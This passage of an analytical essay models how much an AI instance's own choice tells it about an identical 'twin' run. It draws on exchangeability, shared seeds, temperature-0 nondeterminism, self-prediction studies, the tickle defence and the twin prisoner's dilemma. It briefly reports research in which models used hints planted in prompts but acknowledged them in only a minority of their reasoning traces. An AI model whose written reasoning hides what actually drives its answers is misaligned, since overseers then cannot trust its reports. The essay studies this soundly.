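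When the two priors have the same mean and variance, ρ is the same-prompt value multiplied by the correlation between θ₁ and θ₂. If the means or variances differ, an instance can learn more about a twin in different circumstances than about an exact copy. In the earlier temperature example, the instance knew that two scores differed by 1 but not which answer had the higher one. At temperature 1, its ρ was 0.21 for a twin at the same temperature, but it is 0.45 for a twin at temperature 0.25, because at that lower temperature the same score difference almost determines the twin's answer.

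The evidence can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request 5% of the time on average and a borderline request 50% of the time, with a covariance of 0.01. An instance that refuses the harmless request should raise its credence that its twin will refuse the borderline one from 0.50 to 0.70. An instance that refuses the borderline request should raise its credence that its twin will refuse the harmless one only from 0.05 to 0.07.

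ρ can even be negative. Some models may favour whichever option comes first in a list. If an instance thinks its model picks the first option with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and its twin sees the same two options in reverse order, then θ₂ = 1 − θ₁ and ρ is −0.64. Choosing A is then good evidence that the twin chooses B.

The covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so a long enough record from either prompt brings ρ close to zero. An instance that knows how often its twin's prompt leads to an A learns nothing about that twin from its own action, even if it knows nothing about its own θ.

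Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of simple rewordings in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording at temperature 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it was different. Rewording increased disagreement between answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right.

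These rates can be converted into a correlation ρ, because two answers with the same mean μ differ with probability 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ). If Qwen-3 8B is right half the time, ρ is 0.87 for a twin with the same wording and 0.66 for one with different wording. If it is right 70% of the time, the values are 0.84 and 0.59. These values are for an instance with no information about its question except which benchmark it came from. A paraphrase therefore keeps about 70% to 75% of the correlation, but the researchers kept only paraphrases that preserved the meaning. Two copies with different system prompts, or in the middle of different conversations, could be much less correlated.

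### Partial exchangeability

De Finetti dealt with this kind of case in a 1938 paper, using the example of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, a person may judge all the tosses exchangeable. If they look completely different, she may think that tosses of one say nothing about the other. In between, she can have beliefs that are *partially exchangeable*: her joint probability stays the same when results from one coin change places with each other, but it may change when a result moves from one coin to the other. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman developed the idea further in a 1980 essay on de Finetti's generalisations of exchangeability. (Poirier uses the same term for a different weakening, which leads to sequences where each result depends on the one before.)

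For a language model, the groups are prompts. De Finetti's theorem has a version for two groups that could each continue forever. The probability of a particular set of answers, with s₁ As among n₁ runs of the first prompt and s₂ among n₂ runs of the second, is

$$\int \theta_1^{s_1}(1-\theta_1)^{n_1-s_1}\,\theta_2^{s_2}(1-\theta_2)^{n_2-s_2}\, dF(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

Here F is a joint distribution over θ₁ and θ₂, the probabilities for the two prompts. If F puts all its weight on θ₁ = θ₂, the answers to both prompts form one exchangeable sequence. If θ₁ and θ₂ are independent under F, answers to one prompt are no evidence about answers to the other.

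With two groups of runs, it matters which group each A came from, and not only how many As there were, as with one exchangeable sequence. The earlier instance gave even odds to θ₂ = θ₁ and to no relation between them. If it knows of one A from its own prompt and one B from the other, its credence that a further run of its own prompt gives an A is 0.6. If its own prompt gave the B and the other gave the A, its credence is 0.4. Someone who judged all the runs exchangeable would say 0.5 in both cases.

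An instance can read its own prompt but often can't read its twin's. It then has to judge how likely the twin is to have the same prompt, or one that differs only in ways the model ignores, such as the date. It also has to judge how closely the two probabilities move together if the prompts do differ. If q is the chance that the prompts are effectively the same, and this chance doesn't depend on θ₁, then

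$$\rho = q\,\rho_{\text{same}} + (1-q)\,\rho_{\text{different}}.$$

With q = 0.6 and the uniform priors above, ρ is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/6, or about 0.27. A statement in the prompt that the other player is reading the same text raises q to 1 only if the instance fully believes it.

### One seed for both runs

Suppose the twins again have the same prompt, and the instance knows that θ is exactly 0.5. With separate draws, ρ would be zero. But if the operator has fixed the seed to make a test repeatable and starts both twins from it, both runs use the same random numbers. If the rest of the computation is also identical, the twins give the same answer, and ρ is 1.

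This doesn't contradict de Finetti's theorem. θ is an average over seeds, while the theorem is about the long-run share of As in the sequence that contains the instance and its twin. If every run in that sequence uses the same seed, the share is either 0 or 1, depending on the seed. The instance knows that θ is 0.5 but doesn't know the seed, so its F puts half its weight on each value. Knowing θ fixes the mean of F but leaves its variance at 0.25, the largest possible.

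If there is only some chance q of a shared seed, and ρ would otherwise be ρ₀, then

$$\rho = q + (1-q)\rho_0.$$

A record of a thousand runs from other seeds can bring ρ₀ down to about 0.001, but it doesn't change q, the probability that the twins share a seed. If an instance puts that probability at 5%, its ρ stays at or above 0.05 however long the record gets. The instance would learn more from a single answer by a run that certainly used the same seed.

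A shared seed also links twins with different prompts. Let the instance's θ₁ be 0.7 and the twin's θ₂ be 0.6, with both values known. The software prints A in each run if its random number is below that run's θ. Both runs use the same number, so the instance does A whenever the twin does. The twin does A with probability 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 if the instance does A, and never if the instance does B. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that most current software instead adds a random amount to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. For a choice between two tokens, this gives the same result. But in a long answer, the texts soon diverge and the software applies the same random numbers to different scores, so the final answers needn't match.

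*EigenAI* (2026) reports a test of how closely runs that share a seed match in practice, using a system built to make model outputs reproducible. In the test, 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of graphics chip and the same software matched exactly. Between two types of chip, the scores differed by about one part in ten million. The developers were testing their own product.

Under less tightly controlled conditions, Karvonen and colleagues replayed a provider's output on a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and found that more than 98% of tokens matched. Long texts could still diverge. If each token had exactly a 98% chance of matching and mismatches were independent, a 100-token text would match completely only about 13% of the time.

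### Run-to-run differences at temperature 0

Separate seeds shouldn't matter at temperature 0, because there is no random draw. Runs still differ because computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result.

A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. This changes the last digits of the tokens' scores, which can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that this happens without a random number generator. The computation can repeat exactly for a given batch, but users can't control which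 batch their requests join.

The best-known measurement comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab. He asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. When he used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Operators can therefore remove these differences, but doing so makes the model run more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fastest version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

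The 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts, but how often two runs match depends on what counts as the action. Two runs picked at random would have produced the same full text less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, however. At the next token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City. If the action were only that choice of words, two random runs would have matched about 98% of the time.

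Later work confirms that the differences come from near-ties. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a model's results on texts processed alone with its results on the same texts in a batch of 32. Running a text alone twice never changed the model's preferred token. For a very small Qwen model, batching changed it at 62 of 32,640 positions, and in every case the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other. About 4% of all positions were that close. At those rates, a 200-token chain of reasoning would contain about nine near-ties, and around three in ten such chains would diverge. On a set of school maths problems, 53.8% of outputs differed in at least one token before training with the paper's method, and 38.1% did afterwards.

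Final answers vary less than the full text of responses. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the same wording at temperature 0, correctness changed in between 0.2% and 4.9% of cases. For a model that is right half the time, that corresponds to a ρ between 0.90 and 0.996. So for an instance that can't tell in advance which answer its model gives, a twin at temperature 0 is a nearly perfect copy. The match is least reliable when the decision is closely balanced, because a tiny change in the scores can then alter the outcome.

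An instance also can't be sure that a temperature of 0 is in effect. Akimitsu found that OpenAI's interface rejected a temperature setting for GPT-5.5. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. When Akimitsu ran that model twice with the temperature set to 0, it reached the same correct answer by two different derivations. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured ten models' capacity on a task five times each. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a temperature of 0, and its results agreed with each other no more often than those of the nine models without a temperature control. This is only one model on one task, but it is a reason not to assume that setting the temperature to 0 will make runs agree.

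Differences at temperature 0 are not independent from run to run either. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found exactly the same error statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the chip added numbers in the same order for all three. Twins in batches of those sizes would then get the same rounding errors, as if they shared a seed that neither could see.

Runs made on the same day may also be linked. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports that early runs at temperature 0 agreed within a day but shifted between days. In one case, nine of ten runs gave the same verdicts on one day, and all three runs gave the opposite answer six days later. If the odd run on the first day also gave the opposite answer, there were four minority answers among 13 runs. If we treat all 13 runs as exchangeable, the chance that the last three would all be in the minority is 4/286,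 about 1.4%. This is weak evidence, since Mohammadi presumably picked the case because it was striking. He also doesn't say what changed between the two days, and the company might have updated its software.

The way runs are grouped matters for an instance with a long record. Suppose a hidden daily condition sets θ to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability and independently each day. An instance that has read years of logs knows that the average is 0.5. If it has seen no outputs from today, the correlation ρ between its action and a twin's is still 0.64 for a twin running today, but 0 for one running next week. The runs are exchangeable within a day and only partially exchangeable across days. The instance would learn far more about what a twin will do today from a record of today's outputs than from the years of logs.

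### Draws that depend on each other

The hidden links discussed so far make twins more alike, but a hidden link can also make them less alike. Suppose a hat holds one slip marked A and one marked B, and each twin takes a slip and gives the answer on it. The results A-then-B and B-then-A each have a probability of one half. The answers are exchangeable because swapping the twins doesn't change these probabilities. But if one instance draws A, its twin must have B, so ρ is −1.

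No distribution over a shared θ can reproduce this, because independent draws match with probability θ² + (1 − θ)², which is at least 1/2 for every θ, and here the probability of a match is 0. De Finetti's theorem doesn't apply because the hat is empty after two draws.

With more runs, such strong disagreement is impossible. Let N exchangeable answers each count as 1 for an A and 0 for a B. Each has a variance of μ(1 − μ), and each pair has a covariance of ρμ(1 − μ). There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the total number of As is

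$$N\mu(1-\mu) + N(N-1)\rho\,\mu(1-\mu) = N\mu(1-\mu)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho].$$

A variance can't be negative, so

$$\rho \ge -\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

The lowest possible ρ is −1 for two runs, −1/9 for ten and about −0.001 for a thousand. If the sequence of runs could go on forever, ρ can't be negative. The minimum occurs when the number of As is fixed in advance. For example, suppose ten instances draw without replacement from a hat holding five As and five Bs. An instance's credence that any given twin has an A is then 4/9 if it draws A itself and 5/9 if it draws B.

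When slips are drawn from a hat, the formula gives a negative ρ only if the instance is less uncertain about the total number of As than it would be for N separate draws at a known θ of μ. If it thinks every number of As from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the variance of the total is 10, compared with 2.5 for ten fair coin flips. Its ρ is then +1/3, as it is for an instance with a uniform prior over θ and no record.

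Diaconis and Freedman showed in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) how far a short sequence can depart from de Finetti's theorem. For any k answers from a set of N exchangeable ones, some distribution over a shared θ gives the probability of every event involving those k answers with an error of at most k(k − 1)/N. For yes/no answers, the error is also at most 4k/N, which is the smaller limit when k is above 5. For a pair from a set of a thousand, the error is at most 0.002. For the two slips in the hat, the limit is 1, which is no constraint because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

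Here N is the number of runs that could have been part of the exchangeable sequence, however many the operator actually makes. There is no limit to how many ordinary samples could be drawn from a model, so the theorem holds exactly for them.

Real sampling methods can create negative links when an operator wants several different answers. Diverse beam search builds several texts in parallel and lowers the scores of words that other groups have already used. Stochastic beam search, which Kool, van Hoof and Welling introduced in 2019, draws complete texts without replacement, so it never returns the same text twice. For a one-token choice between A and B, two such samples behave exactly like the two slips in the hat. For long answers, the effect may be negligible, because if thousands of different texts end in A, excluding one hardly changes the chance that the next text also ends in A.

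Arithmetic sampling, from Vilnis and colleagues (2023), spaces out the random numbers instead. In a simple version, one twin uses a random number u between 0 and 1, and the other uses u + 0.5, minus 1 if the result is 1 or more. If θ is known to be 0.5, exactly one of the two numbers is below θ, so the twins always disagree. If θ is known to be 0.7, both answer A with probability 0.4, and ρ is about −0.43.

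When θ is unknown, uncertainty about it adds a positive correlation that counteracts this negative link. For a given θ, the chance that both runs answer A is 2θ − 1 if θ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over a uniform prior, this is 1/4, the same as the chance that two independent fair coins both land heads. With this prior the two effects cancel exactly, so ρ is 0 and an instance's own answer is no evidence about its twin's.

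## An instance that can predict its own behaviour

An instance that knows θ, the probability it shares with its twin, learns nothing about its twin from its own action. It might know θ because somebody has measured it. It might also have a rough idea of θ from introspection, or notice which way it is leaning before it answers.

### A measured probability

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), researchers read θ directly from the token probabilities for each pair of moral vignettes, in each order of presentation. With human subjects, as the study points out, researchers can only estimate such probabilities from repeated choices. They must also use repeated runs to estimate θ for a model that reasons before it answers, and those runs count as evidence about θ, like any other record.

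Telling the instance the result is harder, because adding "you answer A in 70% of runs" to the prompt can change θ, just as pasting in a record can. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.2 + 0.6x when told that its probability is x. If it is told 0.7, it answers A only 62% of the time, but if it is told 0.5, it answers A exactly half the time, so the statement is true. Whenever θ varies continuously with the stated figure, at least one figure will be correct when stated. An operator who finds such a figure and includes it in both prompts tells the twins their true θ, and if they believe it, ρ is zero.

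### An introspective estimate

Suppose nobody has told the instance its θ, but it has a rough sense of how it tends to answer. Such an estimate can be valued by the number of observed runs, m, that would be equally informative. An estimate e worth m observations changes a Beta(a, b) prior to Beta(a + me, b + m(1 − e)), so

$$\rho = \frac{1}{a+b+m+1}.$$

If the instance has also read n outputs, the denominator increases by n, unless the estimate is already based on those outputs.

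Researchers could find m by asking a model to estimate its θ on many prompts and then measuring θ on each. Let r be the correlation between the estimates and the true values. If the values of θ follow a Beta distribution across prompts, the share of As in m runs has a squared correlation of m/(a + b + m) with θ. Setting r² equal to this gives

$$m = (a+b)\,\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}.$$

The results for a uniform prior are:

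| Correlation of estimates with θ | Observations they are worth | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 0.01 |

A correlation of 0.7 is less informative here than reading two outputs, though it would be impressive in most psychology experiments. The formula also leaves out any constant bias. A model whose estimates are always 0.2 too high can have a correlation of 1, but an instance that doesn't correct for the bias will still be wrong about its twin.

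### How well models predict themselves

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues asked models how they would respond to a hypothetical prompt and compared the predictions with their actual responses. Without special training, most models were less accurate than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Only GPT-4o did better than that, and only slightly.

The forecaster needs to know how the model usually answers but nothing about the particular prompt. With two possible answers and a uniform prior over θ, it would be right half the time. Someone who saw one run of the prompt and predicted the same answer again would be right two thirds of the time, and someone who knew θ exactly would be right three quarters of the time. A single observation therefore provides two thirds of the possible improvement. By this measure, GPT-4o's self-knowledge helped much less than one observation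 would. The comparison is rough, because the experiment covered various properties of the responses, and a model can know something about its θ and still make poor predictions.

Training helps a model predict its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to do this and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model predicted it. This suggests that the first model used information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal.

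Researchers disagree about what that information is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation, in which models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements, for example about whether a sentence is grammatical, tracked its own sentence probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

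The twin correlation depends on how accurately an instance estimates its own behaviour, whether it looks inward or reasons from what it knows about similar models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues used fine-tuning to give models random preferences, then asked about those preferences in a separate conversation. Ordinary models could not guess the preferences from common sense about what people prefer, and their reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the true values. The review notes that a fine-tuned model might succeed by recalling a stored fact about itself instead of observing its own decision process. A stored fact would lower ρ just as well on familiar choices, but it might not cover an unfamiliar dilemma.

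*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task close to what an instance in a dilemma has to do. A model reads an ethical dilemma and, without solving it, predicts the probabilities its "future self" will give each action after step-by-step reasoning. But the model is predicting the probabilities it will state, which may be far from how often it takes each action.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows how large that difference can be. GPT-4o was asked to simulate a fair coin in 200 calls at temperature 1, but one side came up 97.5% of the time, an error of 47.5 percentage points. When it instead wrote down the probabilities and ordinary software sampled from them, the error was 2 points. Asking it to reason first reduced the error in its own flips to 11 points.

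An instance that treated its stated 50% as its θ would conclude ρ was 0. If it knew that the model picked one side 97.5% of the time but not which side, the correct ρ would be 0.90.

An instance also can't choose its own θ by deciding to randomise. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested models by asking them to answer "1" with a given probability p, using 100 separate calls for each value of p. The models nearly always gave one answer when p was below some threshold and the other when it was above. When a single call asked for two decisions, the second seemed to compensate for the first. With many decisions per call, the frequency of "1" came closer to p, but the number of "1"s varied much less from call to call than it would with independent draws. An instance that plans to cooperate 70% of the time may therefore have a twin that nearly always cooperates.

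None of these experiments reports how closely a model's estimates of its own choice frequencies match the measured frequencies, so m can't be calculated from them. For untrained models of GPT-4o's generation, a reasonable guess is that m is less than one observation. If m were half an observation, ρ would fall from 0.33 to 0.29 under a uniform prior. Current models are much more capable and may predict their own choices better.

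A direct test would run a hundred dilemmas a hundred times each and ask the model for its estimates in separate conversations. The question would have to describe the situation fully. For this reason, *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), which has models forecast their own later moves in a trust game, gives them a standard description of the opponent.

### The tickle defence

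Philosophers have discussed the effect of noticing an inclination since the early 1980s, as part of a dispute between two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by the outcomes to expect given that one performs it, while causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the outcomes the act causes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. CDT recommends taking both, because her choice can't change what is in the closed box.

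Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a thoughtful follower of EDT would also take both boxes. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the idea with an agent who feels a tickle in her finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no more information about the box, so even EDT tells her to take the extra thousand. People don't get such tickles, but Eells thought that a rational agent always has a substitute, because whatever makes the predictor right must influence her through her beliefs and desires, which she can know. He called this knowledge a "metatickle".

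A two-stage model applies the argument to twins. Each run first forms an inclination Z, which is towards A with probability φ and towards B otherwise. The run then acts on Z, except for a small chance ε that it slips and does the opposite. The action probability is therefore

$$\theta = \varphi(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\varphi)\varepsilon.$$

The twins share φ and ε, but their inclinations and slips are separate draws. The instance knows ε but not φ.

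Suppose the instance notices that it is inclined towards A. It will now do A with probability 1 − ε, whatever the value of φ. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\varphi \mid Z, \text{act}) \propto P(\text{act} \mid Z, \varphi)\,P(\varphi \mid Z) = P(\text{act} \mid Z)\,P(\varphi \mid Z).$$

The factor P(act | Z) is the same for every φ, so it cancels. Once the instance knows Z, its action is independent of φ, and therefore of θ and of what the twin does. With a uniform prior over φ and an ε of 0.05, its credences are:

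| What the instance knows | Credence that the twin does A |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| It did A (inclination not noticed) | 0.635 |
| It did B (inclination not noticed) | 0.365 |
| It is inclined towards A | 0.65 |
| It was inclined towards A and did A | 0.65 |
| It was inclined towards A and did B | 0.65 |

ρ is 0.27 if the instance hasn't noticed its inclination and 0 if it has. Noticing the inclination moved its credence slightly more than the action would have, and after that, neither action moves it any further.

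The instance is still uncertain about θ. Its variance for φ has dropped only from 1/12 to 1/18, so it could still learn a lot about the model, but not from its own action.

Jeffrey applied the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by defecting (informing on the other), whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. Jeffrey wrote that someone who has finished deliberating knows "nearly as much" about the other prisoner's choice as she will after acting. If that is right, an instance that follows EDT should defect against its twin.

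### Partway through the reasoning

A language model's inclination can show up in what it writes. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) includes a summary of a model's thinking after it was asked for a random digit. The model discusses how to format its answer "if I sampled 2" before reporting that its "mental RNG" (random number generator) has produced a 2, so the draw appears to have happened before the model reported it.

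An instance partway through its reasoning is in effect running on a longer prompt, which consists of the original prompt and everything it has written so far. Let c be the probability that it ends with A from this point. The twin starts from the original prompt and does A with probability θ. The formula for different prompts then gives

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(c,\theta)}{\mu_c(1-\mu_c)},$$

where μ_c is the instance's average for c, and all the credences take into account what it has written so far.

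Suppose the text leans towards A, and the instance thinks two explanations are equally likely: the model has a firm habit (c = 1, θ = 0.9), or it wavers (c = 0.8, θ = 0.5). The instance's credence that its twin does A is 0.70. If the instance finishes with A, this rises only to 0.72. If it changes its mind and finishes with B, the model must be one that wavers, and the credence drops to 0.50. ρ is 0.22, almost entirely because of the drop that would follow an unlikely change of mind. If the instance knew c exactly, ρ would be 0, even if c were only 0.6.

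The instance therefore gets evidence about the twin gradually, as it writes. A line such as "my twin will probably reason the same way, so I should cooperate" is evidence that the twin writes something similar. Most of the change in the instance's credence has usually happened by the time it prints its final letter.

### Problems with the defence

The defence depends on the instance reading its inclination accurately. Suppose that what it notices is right only some of the time. With the same uniform prior and 5% chance of a slip, ρ becomes:

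| How often the noticed inclination is correct | ρ |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 |

If the instance reads its inclination correctly 80% of the time, ρ barely falls, because the action then shows the inclination much more accurately than introspection did. The action becomes nearly uninformative only if the instance reads its inclination more reliably than it acts on it.

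A model's written reasoning may not be accurate enough for an instance to predict its own behaviour from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. When something missing from the text helps decide the answer, an instance that has read all its own reasoning can still learn something about the model from the answer.

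The defence also needs an inclination that the instance can notice while its choice is still open, but an agent may discover its inclination only by deciding. If the first sign that an instance leans towards A is the line in which it chooses A, then the inclination and the choice are the same event. The choice itself then changes the instance's credence about the twin, although no later action does, and a follower of EDT can take that into account while choosing.

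*Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes how Eells's agent might reach this state. She works out which option looks better, leans towards it, recalculates to account for that leaning, and repeats. Brian Skyrms showed that this process can stall if her choice is strong evidence while she is undecided but becomes weaker evidence as she grows certain of what she will do.

In Newcomb's problem, the two options are equally good when taking one box raises the probability of the million by 0.001, because a thousand dollars is a thousandth of a million. Suppose this increase is 0.8 when the agent is undecided and shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is her credence that she will take both boxes. Taking one box then looks better whenever p is between about 0.03% and 99.97%. From almost any starting point, she moves towards taking one box until p is about 0.03%, where the options are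 equally good, and she stays there. She ends up almost sure of taking one box, although Eells wanted her to take both.

Huttegger drops the link between certainty and the strength of the evidence. He assumes instead that the evidence weakens because the agent learns about her own inclinations as she deliberates, whether or not she becomes certain of her choice. She may lean towards one box for a while, but she ends up taking both. The defence then works for an agent whose deliberation reveals those inclinations. Huttegger accepts that the theories can still conflict when an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective.

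Slips can cause such a conflict. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses Bas van Fraassen's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the prisoners tend to slip together. Suppose twins always slip together and the instance knows it is inclined towards A. With the uniform prior, the twin has the same inclination with probability 2/3. If the instance does A, neither has slipped, so the twin does A with probability 2/3. If it does B, both have slipped, so the twin does A with probability 1/3. So ρ is 1/3 even though the instance knows its inclination. A shared seed could have this effect if it links the last few random draws in both runs.

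Eells and Elliott Sober replied that an agent who thinks decision theory is worth applying should regard the direction of her slips as random. Armendt answered that slips can be correlated without making deliberation pointless. That seems right, since an instance that acts on its inclination 95% of the time still has good reason to decide carefully.

### Can an agent have credences about its own choice?

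Every calculation of μ so far assumes that an instance can assign a probability to its own action before it acts. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that a rational agent can do this while deliberating. If they are right, an instance that is still deciding has no credence about whether it will do A.

In a 1977 paper, Spohn starts from the idea that people's credences show in the odds at which they will bet. Suppose a diner slightly prefers red wine, and someone offers her a bet that she will order white. If she would gain $10, she accepts the bet and orders white, whether she stakes $1 at ten to one or $10 at even odds. Her willingness to bet therefore depends on the gain and doesn't reveal how likely she thinks she is to order white. Spohn also argues that probabilities for one's own acts have no use, because an agent picks the act she likes best, however likely she is to pick it.

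Levi argued that if an agent assigns probabilities to her own options, the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. He claimed that such an agent must be certain that she will choose rationally. Any option that isn't rational then has probability zero, so she can't regard it as a real possibility.

Hájek rejects these arguments in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He says betting odds are a poor measure of credence whenever the bet affects the outcome. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so. Against Levi, he points out that a rational agent can doubt her own rationality. Even if she is sure she will choose rationally, she may not yet have worked out which option is rational. And someone who is certain she won't order white wine can still order it. Hájek also thinks credences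 about one's own acts are useful, for instance in the standard formula for EDT and in Skyrms's model of deliberation.

He adds that the ban would spread to other beliefs. If he believes that a twin will choose as he does, any credence about the twin's choice commits him to the same credence about his own, so he would have to give up both. He also imagines someone who knows about two agents' decisions and knows that she is one of them, but not which one. She would have to give up her credences about both. Two instances with the same prompt can easily be in this position, since neither can tell from the text which run it is. It would be strange if an instance could estimate how a logged run would end, but lost that ability once it suspected the run was its own.

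The dispute isn't settled. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi defended his view against other criticisms, which Rabinowicz (2002) had made in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, agrees that some of the arguments Hájek attacks are faulty but says he overlooks the most plausible version of the view. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, propose a version they consider valid and attribute some of the disagreement to terminology.

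The twin correlation would still hold even if Spohn and Levi were right, as long as the instance can have conditional credences. It could believe that its twin does A with probability 2/3 if it does A itself, and 1/3 if it does B, without assigning any probability to its own choice. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so they don't have to be calculated from unconditional ones. ρ would then still be 1/3.

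## The prisoner's dilemma between two samples

A rise in an instance's credence about its twin from 0.5 to 0.67 matters for its decision only if it changes the best choice. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two instances each cooperate or defect without communicating. An instance gets T if it alone defects, R if both cooperate, P if both defect and S if it alone cooperates, with T > R > P > S. Defecting yields T − R more if the twin cooperates and P − S more if the twin defects, so an instance that cares only about its own payoff always defects under CDT. Under EDT, its choice depends on ρ.

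### The threshold

EDT weights each payoff by the credence in the twin's action given the instance's own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry sets out. Let A be cooperation, so that μ is the credence in cooperation before the instance takes its own action into account. The credence that the twin cooperates is ρ + (1 − ρ)μ if the instance cooperates and (1 − ρ)μ if it defects. For a positive ρ, the instance can therefore calculate as if its twin copied its action with probability ρ, and otherwise cooperated with probability μ whatever the instance did. Nothing copies anything, but the numbers come out the same. The expected payoffs are

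$$\text{cooperate: } \rho R + (1-\rho)[\mu R + (1-\mu)S], \qquad \text{defect: } \rho P + (1-\rho)[\mu T + (1-\mu)P].$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of cooperating,

$$\rho(R-P) - (1-\rho)g, \qquad g = \mu(T-R) + (1-\mu)(P-S).$$

Here g is the gain from defecting when the instance's action is no evidence about its twin's, and R − P is the gain from cooperating when the twin is certain to match. EDT recommends cooperating when

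$$\rho > \frac{g}{g + R - P}.$$

A footnote to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* gives this rule in terms of variances and leaves the derivation to the reader. In that version, an instance should cooperate when v/(μ(1 − μ) − v) > g/(R − P), where μ(1 − μ) − v is the remaining variance of its action. The left side equals ρ/(1 − ρ), so the two versions are equivalent.

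### Paying one point to give two

The Kimi study mostly uses these payoffs, shown here for one of the two instances:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Instance cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Instance defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting gains one point whatever the twin does, so g is 1 for every μ. R − P is also 1, so the threshold is 1/2.

An instance with a uniform prior and no record has a ρ of 1/3. If it cooperates, it expects 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3 of a point. If it defects, it expects 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 of a point, so under EDT it should defect. With the Jeffreys prior, ρ is 1/2 and both actions have an expected payoff of half a point. With the two-point prior, the expected payoff is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Three instances of the same model that all follow EDT could therefore disagree about what to do because they started from different priors.

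One of the study's prompts describes two market stalls whose owners must each HOLD the standard price or SLASH it. In one published transcript from the first step of training, Kimi K2.6 chose HOLD, reasoning that identical instances reading identical text would give identical answers. This reasoning amounts to the two-point prior. The model considered that different random seeds might make SLASH safer but dismissed the idea. It changed direction several times before settling on HOLD, which suggests that another run could have ended with SLASH.

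A threshold of 1/2 is hard to reach once an instance has seen any earlier outputs. With a Beta(a, b) prior and n outputs seen, ρ exceeds 1/2 only if a + b + n is below 1, so a single earlier output makes every such instance defect. Even a long run of cooperation doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the earlier instance that was almost sure its model behaved like a fair coin has now seen twenty cooperative outputs. If it cooperates, it is nearly certain that its twin will too, so its expected score is almost exactly 1 point. If it defects, it has to conclude that the model behaves like a fair coin after all, which gives it an even chance of 2 points and so an expected score of about 1. Defecting has the higher expected score by less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

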